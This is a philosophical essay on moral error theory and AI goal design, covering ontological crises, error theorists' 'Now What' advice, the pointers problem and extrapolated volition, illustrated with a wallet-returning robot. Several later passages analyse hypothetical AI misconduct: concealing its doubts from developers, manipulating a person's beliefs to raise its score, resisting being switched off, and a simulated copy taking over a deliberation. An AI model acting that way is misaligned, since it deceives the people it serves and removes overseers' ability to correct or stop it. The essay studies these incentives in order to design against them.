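Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that humans valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to be warm rather than merely to feel that it was. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair because they conclude that there is no real heat, only particles that have no temperature individually and make our nerves fire. Others conclude that heat is real and is made of parts. They still want a warm world, and they learn to think of warmth when they think of moving particles. Yudkowsky's rule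 is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

He thinks those who despair are treating a value judgement as part of physics. Heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but no experiment supports the further claim that only basic ingredients are worth caring about.

Yudkowsky then compares three agents:

1. A confused agent, which has feelings about warmth and has not worked out what they imply now that heat has turned out to be motion.
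2. An agent that has erased every feeling about warmth, and does not want any back.
3. An agent that feels about disordered motion as people used to feel about warmth, and wants to go on feeling that way.

The confused agent wants to resolve its confusion, and it can do so by becoming either the agent that has no feelings about warmth or the one that values motion. Neither of those two would take a pill that turned it into the other. The first sees no point in coming to care about warmth, since a warmer world is worth nothing to it. The second refuses because it would do less to keep the world warm after taking the pill. Both are coherent, so the confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be coherent.

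Yudkowsky admits this. He argues for the third agent by appealing to the confused agent's intuition that it would not be sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. That is persuasive if the agent cared only about warmth, but less so if it has other values, because those remain after the warmth term is erased. An AI that gave up "good" but still disliked wasting minutes would have a usable goal, and it would leave wallets on the floor.

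### Caloric, God and "good"

Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose our warmth-lovers had built a moral theory on this, in which caloric makes warm things valuable. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. But they would do better to go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before anyone mentioned caloric, and start again from those. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about the theory that goodness is whatever God commands. Someone who loses faith in God can despair, look for the nearest thing to a God, or return to the feelings that they had attached to God's commands. He finds the third response the most appealing, though all three are coherent.

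Rescue works well for heat because the motion of particles does what people expected heat to do, such as melt ice and pass from hot things to cold ones. "Good" has several candidates, including happiness, the satisfaction of desires, and whatever people would approve of after reflection. The same acts often count as good under all of them, but not always. If a rich man would never miss a wallet and the money would delight the finder, keeping it may produce more happiness even though Ana disapproves. Yudkowsky mentions a milder version of the problem. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both once they knew the difference.

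Moral error theory also rules out some ways of rescuing a goal. The concept of heat survived because moving particles met enough of the conditions for being heat. Joyce claims that nothing meets the conditions for moral concepts, since they include reasons that hold whatever anyone wants. If he is right, an AI that identified goodness with happiness would be making the same kind of mistake as a chemist who identified phlogiston with oxygen. Yudkowsky would dispute those conditions. He thinks it unfair to say that a hunter-gatherer who had never debated metaethics was demanding an irreducible property of rightness. But that is an argument against error theory, so someone who accepts the theory can't use it to rescue the goal.

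An error theorist can still go back to what people cared about before they had a theory. Designers could do this for an AI by replacing 30 × G(r) with 30 × H(r), which counts only whether the owner has the wallet. This is retention if the AI still calls such outcomes good in some repaired sense; otherwise, "good" is no longer part of its goal. The owner gets the wallet in both cases.

Yudkowsky leaves open how far back to go. He notes that Christian theology seems to have played an important part in the growth of opposition to slavery, so someone who discarded every conviction that had ever depended on a factual mistake might discard their opposition to slavery. But keeping all of one's explicit moral theories would mean keeping the incoherent and cruel ones too. He suggests that the answer may depend on what each method turns out to produce.

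Yudkowsky also imagines aliens born with the feeling that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, because she knows everything. When they learn that she doesn't, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They can only accept a queen who knows a great deal or try to build a better one. The envelope robot is in a similar position but has no queen. An AI would be in that position too if its designers gave it only the instruction "bring about whatever is good" and didn't also teach it to care about particular things, such as lost wallets and trapped deer.

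The advice that we *should* rescue our values is circular, because "should" may itself need rescuing. Yudkowsky replies that the circle is consistent, since people who have rescued "should" will agree that they should have. But the agent that erased its feelings about warmth is consistent too. Under the widest version of error theory, no claim about what anyone ought to do is true, including this advice. An agent that already wanted to follow the advice might still do so.

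### Whether the argument reaches the motive

Expressivists would say that the crisis need not arise. If Ana is expressing support for returning wallets when she calls it good, her support doesn't depend on a fact that might turn out not to exist. If an AI's goal works the same way, w × G(r) is only a roundabout way of writing w × H(r), and a proof that nothing is good wouldn't change the AI's choices. This account may fit Ana, but it doesn't fit every possible agent, because Carlsmith's robot has a goal that does depend on such a fact. Engineers would have to find out which kind of goal an AI has, perhaps by changing what it believes about goodness and checking whether it still returns wallets.

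De Blanc's crisis also requires an agent that replaces one set of terms with another. A reader who replied to Armstrong pointed out that some designs never do this. If programmers write the goal in the same terms as the prior, the probabilities from which the agent starts learning, the agent can never leave those terms. It either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to describe its new observations in the old terms. Its goal still applies, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind. If the prior of such an AI included goodness, the AI could become almost certain that no outcome has any goodness, but it would keep the variable, so it would be like the envelope robot.

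Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggests that people keep their everyday picture of the world, along with the values that go with it, and consult physics only when it helps them predict something. They therefore don't need to decide which movements of particles count as pain. An AI could likewise predict with a new model but evaluate with an older one, and keep ranking outcomes by how good they are after it has stopped believing that goodness exists.

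More recently, Dai has argued that philosophical doubt could make it harder to build an AI that reliably serves people. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent AI should be uncertain about it. But if it thinks there might be objective moral facts, it can't be sure that doing what people want is right, because the facts might require something else. Developers who train it to be fully committed to human wishes would then be discouraging it from reasoning well about ethics. Dai thinks such training might lead the AI to hide its doubts or to adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, the family of views that includes error theory. An AI that believes there are no moral facts has no reason to fear that they conflict with its instructions.

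If he is right, an AI that tells its developers that nothing is good gives them little evidence that Mackie's arguments are sound, or even that the arguments convinced it. Training might have produced the same answer because it was convenient.

Dai's argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, which he thinks is true of current designs and will remain so for the foreseeable future. With the goal 30 × H(r) − c(r), those beliefs would not affect its motives. The AI could switch from realism to error theory and still take the same wallets to the same office. With 30 × G(r) in the goal, adopting either view could change what it did. One person who replied to Dai suggested dividing the work among several systems, so that one did philosophical research, another made plans for people or institutions, and others followed instructions. They left open whether this would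 remove the conflict. The people who received the philosophical system's conclusions, who might include Bob, would still have to decide whether to act on them.

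## What error theorists advise, and whether the advice suits a machine

People who accept moral error theory have to decide what to do about it. In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) imagines a philosopher, Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending the theory. He finds his friend Rachel watching a news report about a serial killer. "God, this is awful!" she says, and asks whether he agrees. Errol is about to say yes when he remembers that he thinks nothing is awful in the moral sense she intends.

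What should error theorists do with their moral beliefs and moral talk? Lutz calls this the "Now What" problem. The "should" can't be a moral one, so Lutz asks which policy would best serve goals that almost everyone has, such as believing only what is true and getting along with friends. Error theorists like Streumer, who reject every kind of "should", can't put the question this way, and Williams offers them a method that avoids claims about what anyone ought to do.

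Errol can't decide whether to keep his moral beliefs just by noting that they are false. Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, compares them with arithmetic. Even if there were no numbers and "1 + 1 = 2" were strictly false, people would do well to go on believing it. Jaquet lists four things that philosophers want from a solution to the now-what problem. It should keep people from believing falsehoods while still letting moral judgements motivate them, letting them disagree with one another, and letting them reason from one judgement to the next.

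### Stop, carry on, pretend or replace

Abolitionists advise Errol to stop making moral judgements, aloud or in his head. Their best argument is that moral judgements make conflict worse. Ingram (2015), in *After Moral Error Theory, After Moral Realism*, explains that people who merely want different things can often compromise, but someone who thinks morality unconditionally demands one outcome will feel unable to. He thinks this partly explains why the United States Congress gets stuck over budgets. The abolitionists Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner also blame morality for wars. Ingram doubts that it is so much to blame, and admits that everyone in this debate is speculating.

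The main drawback of abolitionism is that Errol would lose moral concepts, which he uses all day. He could stay silent, tell Rachel that the killer did nothing wrong, or say "I hate serial killers" and hope she doesn't notice that he hasn't answered. He may also be unable to stop using moral concepts. Kalf (2023), in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*, quotes William Lycan's opinion that freedom from moral intuitions would take "a steady diet of hard drugs".

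Jonas Olson defends conservationism, the advice to keep one's moral beliefs. Errol would believe in everyday life that killing is wrong, and would attend to error theory only in places like the seminar room. He could then sincerely agree with Rachel, and he would have no habits to break. But he would believe both that killing is wrong and that nothing is wrong. Olson thinks people can hold conflicting beliefs like these. For example, someone who knows that a politician is a liar may still believe her during a brilliant speech. Lutz replies that the listener has simply changed his mind, and will change it back when the speech ends.

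In *Moral Fictionalism*, Joyce says he thinks moral judgements are among the falsehoods that are too useful to throw out. Fictionalists like him advise Errol to make-believe that killing is wrong, as a child on an upturned table thinks "this is a ship". Errol would accept the thought in everyday life and reject it whenever he examined it critically. Joyce's main argument is that this helps against weakness of will. People who know that honesty serves them better in the long run can still talk themselves into pocketing some money today, but that is harder if they think they simply must not.

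Lutz replies that a fiction can control what people do only if they forget that it is one. A Sherlock Holmes enthusiast may tour London to see where Holmes spotted Moriarty, but she doesn't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes. If make-believe stops Errol from stealing, Lutz argues, he is treating the fiction as true. Gerritsen, in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, adds that switching from belief to make-believe would disrupt the moral practices that Joyce hopes to preserve.

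Other philosophers would have Errol replace his moral beliefs with something else. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, recommends attitudes. Errol would disapprove of killing without believing that it has a property of wrongness. Disapproval is neither true nor false, so he would avoid error, and his disapproval would still motivate him. He could still disagree with people, as someone who wants a war to end disagrees with someone who wants it to continue.

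Lutz recommends replacing moral beliefs with beliefs about one's own attitudes. Errol would still say "killing is wrong", but he would mean that he disapproves of killing, which is true. Kalf has defended a wider range of replacements, beliefs about natural facts, which could include the belief that an act causes distress.

Lutz compares Errol to Steve, who is on a scavenger hunt with Rhonda for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda can never remember what a rhombus is, so when Steve sees one he says "There's a square." It isn't a square, but it has the four equal sides they are both looking for. The drawback is that Errol knowingly lets Rachel misunderstand him. Some familiar reasoning also goes wrong. Zhao (2022), in *The Goal Problem in the “Now What” Problem*, points out that if "right" means "approved of by me", then "donating is right because I approve of it" becomes trivially true.

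### "Wrong" and "rong"

Jaquet thinks that these replacements are abolitionism under another name. He argues as follows:

1. Unless the replacements are genuine moral judgements, people who adopt them are abolitionists.
2. The replacements are not genuine moral judgements.
3. So people who adopt them are abolitionists.

Abolitionists object only to moral judgements, and Garner suggests replacing morality with other "motivational aids". Jaquet uses error theory to argue that these replacements are not moral judgements. Error theorists think a judgement is moral only if it claims the kind of fact they reject. If moral judgements could do without that claim, they would survive the discovery that there are no such facts, just as judgements about motion survived the discovery that there is no absolute space, and error theory would be false. Disapproval makes no such claim, so an error theorist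 can't call it a moral judgement.

Someone can keep the word "wrong" and still be an abolitionist. Suppose an abolitionist coins the word "rong" for acts that cause distress, while her neighbour gives exactly that meaning to "wrong". Jaquet finds it far-fetched that one of these is a moral term and the other isn't. He makes an exception for Joyce's fictionalism, because under it Errol would still accept real moral claims in everyday life while rejecting them in the seminar room. But if Errol believed only that killing is wrong *according to the moral fiction*, he would be an abolitionist too, since that is an ordinary belief about a story.

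Kalf replies that abolitionists want to get rid of morality because they think it does harm, so they must avoid saying anything that listeners would take as moralising. Most listeners are not error theorists, so if Errol says "giving to charity is right", they will hear a moral judgement, whatever he means. They will even hear one in "giving to charity maximises utility", much as people at a meeting who hear "Pete's car broke down" will infer that Pete isn't coming. Errol could add that he isn't talking about morality, but Kalf thinks that few people outside philosophy would follow him. So people who favour replacement can say things that abolitionists can't. Kalf concedes that his objection does not apply in a society where everyone accepts error theory.

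Kalf and Jaquet are writing about people, but their dispute also bears on an AI whose designers repair its goal. If the designers replace G(r) with H(r), whether the owner has the wallet, but keep the label "good", the AI still ranks outcomes by something called "good", and in that sense they have retained it. But nobody overhears a term in a goal, so Kalf's reply doesn't apply, and on Jaquet's argument the designers have eliminated the moral concept. Anyone who insists that the repaired term is still moral has to explain why ordinary moral judgements can't be repaired in the same way, and so why error theory is true.

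In a hand-written program, the label has no effect, and the AI would make the same trips if its programmers called the term "item 7". The label might affect a language model, which learned the word "good" from people who also praise and blame one another. If its developers told it to pursue what is "good" and explained that they meant returned wallets, it might start reproaching people who keep wallets they find.

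### Weakness of will, conflict and self-interest

The philosophers' advice depends on facts about human beings that may not hold for an AI. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score can't be tempted to do anything else. If the trip to the lost-property office scores higher, the agent goes, and pretending that it *must* go would add nothing. Joyce's argument about weakness of will therefore gives the agent's designers no reason to make it a fictionalist. A language model works differently and may lose track of a plan during a long task. But losing track need not involve temptation, and a plain reminder might work as well as a moral one.

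Ingram's argument about conflict depends on moral demands being unconditional. An AI with 30 × G(r) in its goal will give up at most 30 minutes for a good outcome, so it already compromises. Its designers could prevent compromise by adding a rule that nothing may override, but a rule about returning wallets would prevent it just as effectively as a rule about goodness.

The people around the AI may still refuse to compromise. If two travellers are quarrelling over a banknote, an AI trying to settle the matter might do better to ask what each would accept than to say who is in the wrong. But Ingram points out that moral realists can be abolitionists too, because moral facts could exist even if talking about them does more harm than good. An AI could therefore follow this advice without accepting error theory.

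Abolitionists also assume that people have plenty besides morality to guide them. Garner would have us work out what is in our short-, middle- and long-term interest. Kalf argues that someone without moral beliefs who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond still has a reason to wade in, because otherwise he would lose his friends and be unable to sleep. These reasons don't apply to a cleaning robot, which has no friends and doesn't sleep. If its goal is 30 × G(r) − c(r) and it gives up "good", only the goal of saving time remains, so it won't stop to save the child.

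Lutz's advice raises a different problem. Errol can replace "killing is wrong" with "I disapprove of killing" because he already disapproved of it. Suppose the robot replaces "returning the wallet is good" with "I favour returning the wallet", where favouring it means scoring the trip above 0, the score for leaving the wallet on the floor. The ten-minute trip scores 30 − 10 = 20 if the robot favours it and −10 if the robot doesn't, so both answers are consistent. The robot has no other attitude to wallets that could decide between them.

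Zhao argues that even the advice to human beings assumes too much about what they want. In one of his examples, George cares about truth and hates twisting words, so abolitionism suits him. Peter believes in an afterlife because it comforts him, and he has similar reasons to keep believing in morality. Both seem normal, and philosophers can't find out by reflection alone how many people are like either of them. An AI may have far stranger goals than George or Peter. If its only goal was to bring about what is good, it has no other goal that could give it a reason to take anyone's advice.

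### Advice for the builders

The people who build an AI do have other goals, so it makes more sense to advise them. They may want travellers to get their wallets back, for instance, and would probably rather not mislead anyone. Suppose they come to accept error theory while their AI still believes that returning wallets is good and has 30 × G(r) in its goal. They could then apply each piece of advice to the AI.

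| Advice | What the builders do | What the AI does if the trip takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism, with nothing added | Delete the term from the goal | Leaves the wallet on the floor |
| Conservationism | Keep the term, and keep the AI believing that returning wallets is good | Takes the wallet to the office |
| Fictionalism | Have the AI act as if returning wallets were good, but deny it under critical questioning | Takes the wallet to the office |
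| Replacement | Put 30 × H(r) in the goal instead | Takes the wallet to the office |

Conservationism is harder to arrange for an AI than for Errol. He can keep error theory to philosophy seminars, but a traveller might ask the AI about Mackie and about a lost wallet in the same conversation. The AI can't assign G(r) a probability near 1 and a probability near 0 at once, so its builders would have to store two probabilities and write a rule for switching between them. A fictionalist AI would need a similar rule, because it might stop returning the wallet if it switched to its critical view on the way to the office.

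With replacement, the builders don't need a switch. Lutz also calls replacement "a kind of safe error theory" because people who follow it may still do what is right if there are moral facts after all. But H(r) covers only wallets, so the builders would have to spell out everything else they care about, including rescuing children from ponds.

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, suggests in *RFC* that people building AI systems assume there are no moral facts, whether or not that is true. He expects this to make their work harder, but thinks they would be less likely to mistake an unsafe design for a safe one. In *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts* (2018), he raises a problem with this approach. People's values conflict, and any policy for resolving the conflicts is itself an assumption about which values should prevail. If Ana thinks finders may keep five euros and the owner disagrees,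 the builders have to choose whose opinion the AI will follow, and they can't deduce the answer from error theory.

### What Errol still knows about Rachel

None of these philosophers advises Errol to forget that Rachel thinks the killing was awful. Even abolitionism, as Ingram defines it, forbids only judgements and sentences that attribute moral properties to acts, and a report of Rachel's belief doesn't attribute any. So an AI could follow any of this advice and still keep B(Ana, G(r)) in its model of Ana.

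Abolitionists may need such beliefs about other people more than anyone. Errol can only foresee that his silence will upset Rachel because he knows what she thinks of murder. If Kalf is right, an abolitionist also has to predict which harmless remarks about charity will strike other people as moralising.

Listeners can misunderstand a belief report too. If the AI answers the bystander with "Most people here would think so", he may take this as a polite yes unless the AI adds that it doesn't share their opinion.

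## Goals that refer to what people believe to be good

If an AI thinks that nothing is good, its builders could put Ana's belief about returning wallets into its goal. In place of 30 × G(r) − c(r), they would write

U(r) = 30 × B(Ana, G(r)) − c(r),

where B(Ana, G(r)) is 1 if Ana believes that outcome r is good, and 0 if she doesn't. If the AI is 90% confident that she thinks it good for the owner to get the wallet back, the ten-minute trip to the office scores 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17, so the AI goes. The score depends on what Ana believes, and Ana exists, so accepting error theory doesn't cause an ontological crisis.

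"Good" now has only a descriptive role, because it appears only inside a statement about Ana. But that statement affects what the AI does. Similarly, if the explorer in the Pacific wants to avoid offending the islanders, he needs the concept of tapu to decide what not to touch, though he still thinks nothing is tapu.

Such a goal takes few bits to state once the AI has a model of Ana. In the earlier example, a separate classifier for the goal took 2,000 bits, whereas picking out one variable from a million takes about 20. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, calls such a short instruction a compressed pointer. An AI with a compressed pointer could have the goal of cooperating with people before it knew much about them, and its goal could be far simpler than theirs. But 20 bits is enough only if the builders know which variable represents Ana's belief. The variables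 in a trained network are not labeled, and one that tracks what Ana says in public might look much the same.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

Ana wants the owner to have the wallet because she thinks that would be good, not because she wants to satisfy her own beliefs. If nothing is good, an AI that acts on her belief is acting on a mistake. John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

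He imagines an AI that tries to find out what he wants by showing him pictures from possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is going on in a country that gets little attention. He would hate that world, but if the pictures don't show the killing, he will rank it as high as the others. If they show mass graves, probably because a news crew filmed them, he will rank it low. The AI may then conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

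The AI would do better to aim at the things a person values than at the person's estimate of them. But Wentworth asks what the AI should do if the person values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and ghosts may not exist.

Wentworth models a person as an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The utility depends on variables in the agent's world model, most of which are latent. People care about trees, cars and one another, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how these things really are, whatever they believe. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. An AI can't learn everything people care about from what they do, because they may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

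The AI therefore has two bad options. If it adopts the person's world model, it takes on the person's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means here. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, but "tree" seems to correspond to something, since examining one tree tells you about others, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice that pattern.

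Wentworth doesn't discuss moral error theory, but if it is true, "good", like "ghost", refers to nothing real. A goal that contains B(Ana, G(r)) avoids this problem by referring to Ana's belief, which exists even if goodness doesn't. The drawback is that Ana never asked for an AI that pursues what she believes to be good. She is like someone who wanted to make ghosts happy and got an assistant who does whatever she thinks would make them happy.

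Demski thinks people often adopt a latent variable because it is convenient and then come to care about it. His example is depression, which people talk about as one condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this more detailed account, and an AI had the details but no variable for depression. The AI might be able to help them more than they could help themselves. But it would go wrong if it adopted the goal of convincing people that depression was cured, and it would do a poor job if it went back to their cruder model.

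Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that he would then want the AI to fail gracefully, which de Blanc's function φ can't do. He would prefer an AI to use whichever models people themselves consider better at tracking what they care about. You might trust an eminent psychiatrist more than yourself to judge how depressed you are, and Ana could similarly trust an AI more than herself to judge how badly an owner misses a wallet. But she would hardly think that a model in which nothing is good tracks goodness better than her own, so under Demski's proposal the AI would have to convince her before dropping the concept on her behalf.

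### Incense for ghosts

Demski says the question about ghosts seems easy to answer, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy. He then imagines a harder case, in which you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you explain honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives as ways of pleasing them. Even this causes no serious problem if the AI knows how you would change your mind on learning the truth, because it can act on the values you would have then. Demski therefore adds that you don't trust your own reaction. You would eventually find something to believe and do, but you have no confidence now that it would be any good.

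If you stopped believing in ghosts, you might go on being honest. You might instead give up everything you had explained by ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might ask which of your values you would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks you would need philosophical help to decide.

One reader replied that a much smaller example would do, such as lighting incense for ghosts. People who say they light it for ghosts may also do it because everyone else does, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, something else must explain the habit, and the person may value some of what explains it. So although it seems obvious that an AI shouldn't light incense if there are no ghosts, doing so might still serve something the person values.

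Suppose Ana lights incense every evening for her grandmother's ghost, and asks the cleaning robot to do it while she is away for a week. The robot knows there are no ghosts, and must choose whether to light the incense anyway. If it also accepts moral error theory, it faces a similar choice when it finds a wallet at her station.

| What the robot acts on | The incense | The wallet |
|---|---|---|
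| Ana's belief as she holds it | Lights it | Takes it to the office |
| What Ana would want if she knew the truth | Doesn't light it, unless she would want to keep up the custom | Depends on how she would react to learning that nothing is good |
| Ana's other reasons | Lights it if she does it to please the neighbours, but not if she only likes the smell | Takes it to the office if she cares about the owner, but not if she only wants to avoid feeling like a thief |

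Acting on the belief as Ana holds it requires the least guesswork and gives her what she asked for. Burning incense will at worst make the flat smoky, but the same policy would be a poor one if she believed that her grandmother's ghost needed Ana's heart pills.

If the robot corrects Ana's belief about ghosts, she still has the rest of her values to judge the result by. Correcting her belief that some things are good is more drastic. If she accepted error theory, she would believe that nothing is good, so B(Ana, G(r)) would be 0 for every outcome, and the trip to the office would score −10. For guidance, the builders would have to ask what she would still *want*. Let V(r) be the number of minutes of trouble that outcome r would be worth to her after the correction. If she gave up only the belief that some things are good and stayed honest, V might still be 30 for a returned wallet, and the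 trip would score 20. If she also stopped caring about everything she had valued because she thought it good, V would be 0. If she reconsidered her values one by one, the score would depend on whether she would have cared about the wallet's owner without that belief.

The robot can avoid some of this speculation by looking for reasons Ana already has. Another of Demski's readers remarked that most people's values don't depend on ghosts, and that he would go on protecting his family without them. Ana may similarly want the owner to be spared a bad week, whatever she thinks about goodness. But not all her reasons apply to a robot. If she returns wallets only because keeping one would make her feel like a thief, she won't care what the robot does with a wallet she never sees.

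### What Fred would want if he knew more

People can be wrong about ordinary facts too. Ana may think it would be good to give a sick passenger the tablets in her handbag because she doesn't know he is allergic to them. An AI that acted on her uncorrected belief would give him the tablets, so there is a strong case for correcting at least her factual mistakes.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

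He proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this for humankind as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agreed, and would consider only the desires that people would want it to consider.

In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Fred made up this reason, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to stop hating would grow stronger over the years even after he learned this, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. He concludes that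 Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Similarly, Ana might still care about owners after she stopped believing in goodness.

Yudkowsky's proposal is less exposed to error theory than a goal that contains B(Ana, G(r)), because it depends on what people would want rather than on what they believe to be good.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. If people's reactions to error theory varied as much as the reactions on Demski's list, the spread would be large. When spread and muddle are too great, the kind of young AI Yudkowsky has in mind leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

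Yudkowsky would not want a human friend to extrapolate someone's wishes very far. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at this kind of extrapolation and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. By that rule, someone helping Ana should leave her moral beliefs alone if she has heard Mackie's arguments and rejected them. But he thinks something as powerful as a genie needs different precautions. If Fred insists on a wish that will kill him, a genie that warns him and then grants it hasn't helped him.

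Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* extends the idea into an account of what "right" means. On this account, people who ask what is right are asking, so far as the question means anything, where their own way of making decisions would lead if extrapolated. If so, some moral judgements could be true and error theory would be false. An AI that followed people's extrapolated wishes would then still have "good" in its goal, with its meaning spelled out. If Joyce is right about what moral words mean, the same AI would have dropped the moral concept from its goal and kept only facts about what people would want.

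### Whose beliefs count

The station's passengers, porters and railway company don't all agree with Ana. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 think finders may keep small sums and would each put up with two minutes of trouble to defend this custom. Ten others think the custom is theft and would each put up with half an hour of trouble to stop it. The other 30 don't care. If the AI went with the larger group, it would let finders keep small sums. If it added up the minutes each group would put up with, it would get 120 for the custom and 300 against, so it would take small sums to the office too.

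Yudkowsky gives no formula, but he favours something closer to adding up minutes. He thinks a strong and consistent preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with it. But it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

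A rule that gives more weight to strong and settled convictions gives fanatics a large say. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would count their convictions only after extrapolation, and that some of these convictions would weaken as people learned more. But Bob's insistence on objective goodness or nothing was neither weak nor muddled, and he had already heard the counterarguments. The builders would still have to decide how much weight to give people like him, and error theory wouldn't help them make that decision.

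### Changing the believers

An AI whose goal is to do what Ana considers good can take the wallet to the office, or it can change what she considers good. Suppose the AI is scored by what Ana believes at the end of the day. If she is certain to approve of returning wallets, the trip scores 30 − 10 = 20. If the AI can persuade her in five minutes that lost wallets are best left where they are, it can leave this one on the floor and score 30 − 5 = 25.

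The builders can remove this incentive by tying the goal to what Ana believes now. Persuading her would then take five minutes and gain nothing, because the goal would still depend on her original disapproval of leaving the wallet on the floor. Demski describes two versions of this remedy.

In one version, the AI always helps Ana as she is at that moment, or as she was very slightly earlier. Its goal then changes whenever she changes her mind, so it may undo on Tuesday what it did on Monday. Demski thinks this may be the best anyone can hope for, since an AI can't fully agree with someone who doesn't fully agree with herself.

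In the other version, the AI serves the person as they were when it was switched on. This keeps its goal stable, but the AI may come into conflict with the person. If Ana later decides that finders may keep five euros, the AI will go on serving the earlier Ana, and it might manipulate the later Ana or stop her from switching it off. Over longer periods, this could be much worse. If an AI's goal were fixed to what most people in a slave-owning society believed to be good, it would still be returning escaped slaves after everyone had come to condemn slavery.

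Extrapolated wishes can be vulnerable to manipulation too. Demski imagines an AI whose goal is to do what an ideal society would decide after careful discussion. Members of this society might simulate the real world to understand what they were deciding about, and their simulation would contain a copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take over the discussion, the AI might expect to do best by having the society ask for something easy.

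Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with the most promising idea he has seen, which is for the AI to plan as if nothing it did could manipulate people's values. But he sees problems with this too. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, and the builders have forbidden the AI to manipulate Sally but not Ben. The AI will then plan as if a remark could change Ben's mind without changing Sally's. When the remark changes both their minds, the plan may make no sense. The approach also requires distinguishing manipulation from ordinary conversation, which Demski doesn't know how to do.

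### When the believers stop believing

Ana might come to accept error theory without any influence from the AI. If the AI's goal depends on what she believes at each moment, every outcome then scores 0 for goodness and the AI leaves wallets on the floor. If the goal depends on what she believed when the AI was switched on, the AI keeps taking wallets to the office, even if nobody still believes that doing so is good.

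Some goals would give the AI a reason to convert Ana. Suppose the builders tell it to avoid whatever she thinks is wrong, and it loses 30 points each time it does something she disapproves of. For each wallet it finds, it either spends ten minutes taking it to the office or loses 30 points for leaving it on the floor. If it could convince her in a two-hour seminar that nothing is wrong, the penalty would disappear for good. The seminar takes as long as twelve trips to the office, so an AI that expected to find more than twelve wallets would do better to hold the seminar. Fixing the goal to her present beliefs removes this reason too, but it doesn't help if she reads Mackie on her own.

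The builders could refer to what people want instead of what they believe is good. As an error theorist, Ana would probably still want owners to get their wallets back, just as Errol presumably disliked serial killers as much after he finished his dissertation as before. Referring to wants would also avoid some problems with error theorists who follow the philosophers' advice. If Ana took up Olson's conservationism, she would believe that returning wallets is good while at the station and doubt it in the seminar room, so an AI that followed her beliefs would need to know where she was. If she took up Joyce's fictionalism, she might not believe it anywhere, but she would still complain about a wallet on the floor.

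However, people want many things that they don't consider good. Ana may want the last seat on the train, or want a rival to lose his job. Her belief about what is good helped the AI distinguish what she wants for herself from what she expects of everybody. To keep that distinction after she accepts error theory, the builders could refer to what she would resent other people for doing, since she might still resent thieves after she stops believing that anything is wrong.

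### Bostrom's fallback

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered giving an AI the goal of doing what is morally right, which he called "moral rightness". People have not worked out what is morally right, so the AI would use its greater intelligence to find out. According to a blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), if the AI can't find suitable moral truths that hold for everyone, it should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

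The robot that looked for an envelope inside Mount Everest had no such fallback, so it could not give up the search. But an AI with a fallback still needs to know when to use it. It may never be certain that there are no moral facts. Bob's AI estimated a 0.2% chance that it was wrong in a way that mattered. It would have moved on to the fallback if its builders had told it to give up below 1%, but it might still be searching if they had told it to wait for certainty. If error theory is true, everything the AI eventually does depends on the fallback, so the builders would need to prepare it as carefully as the main goal.

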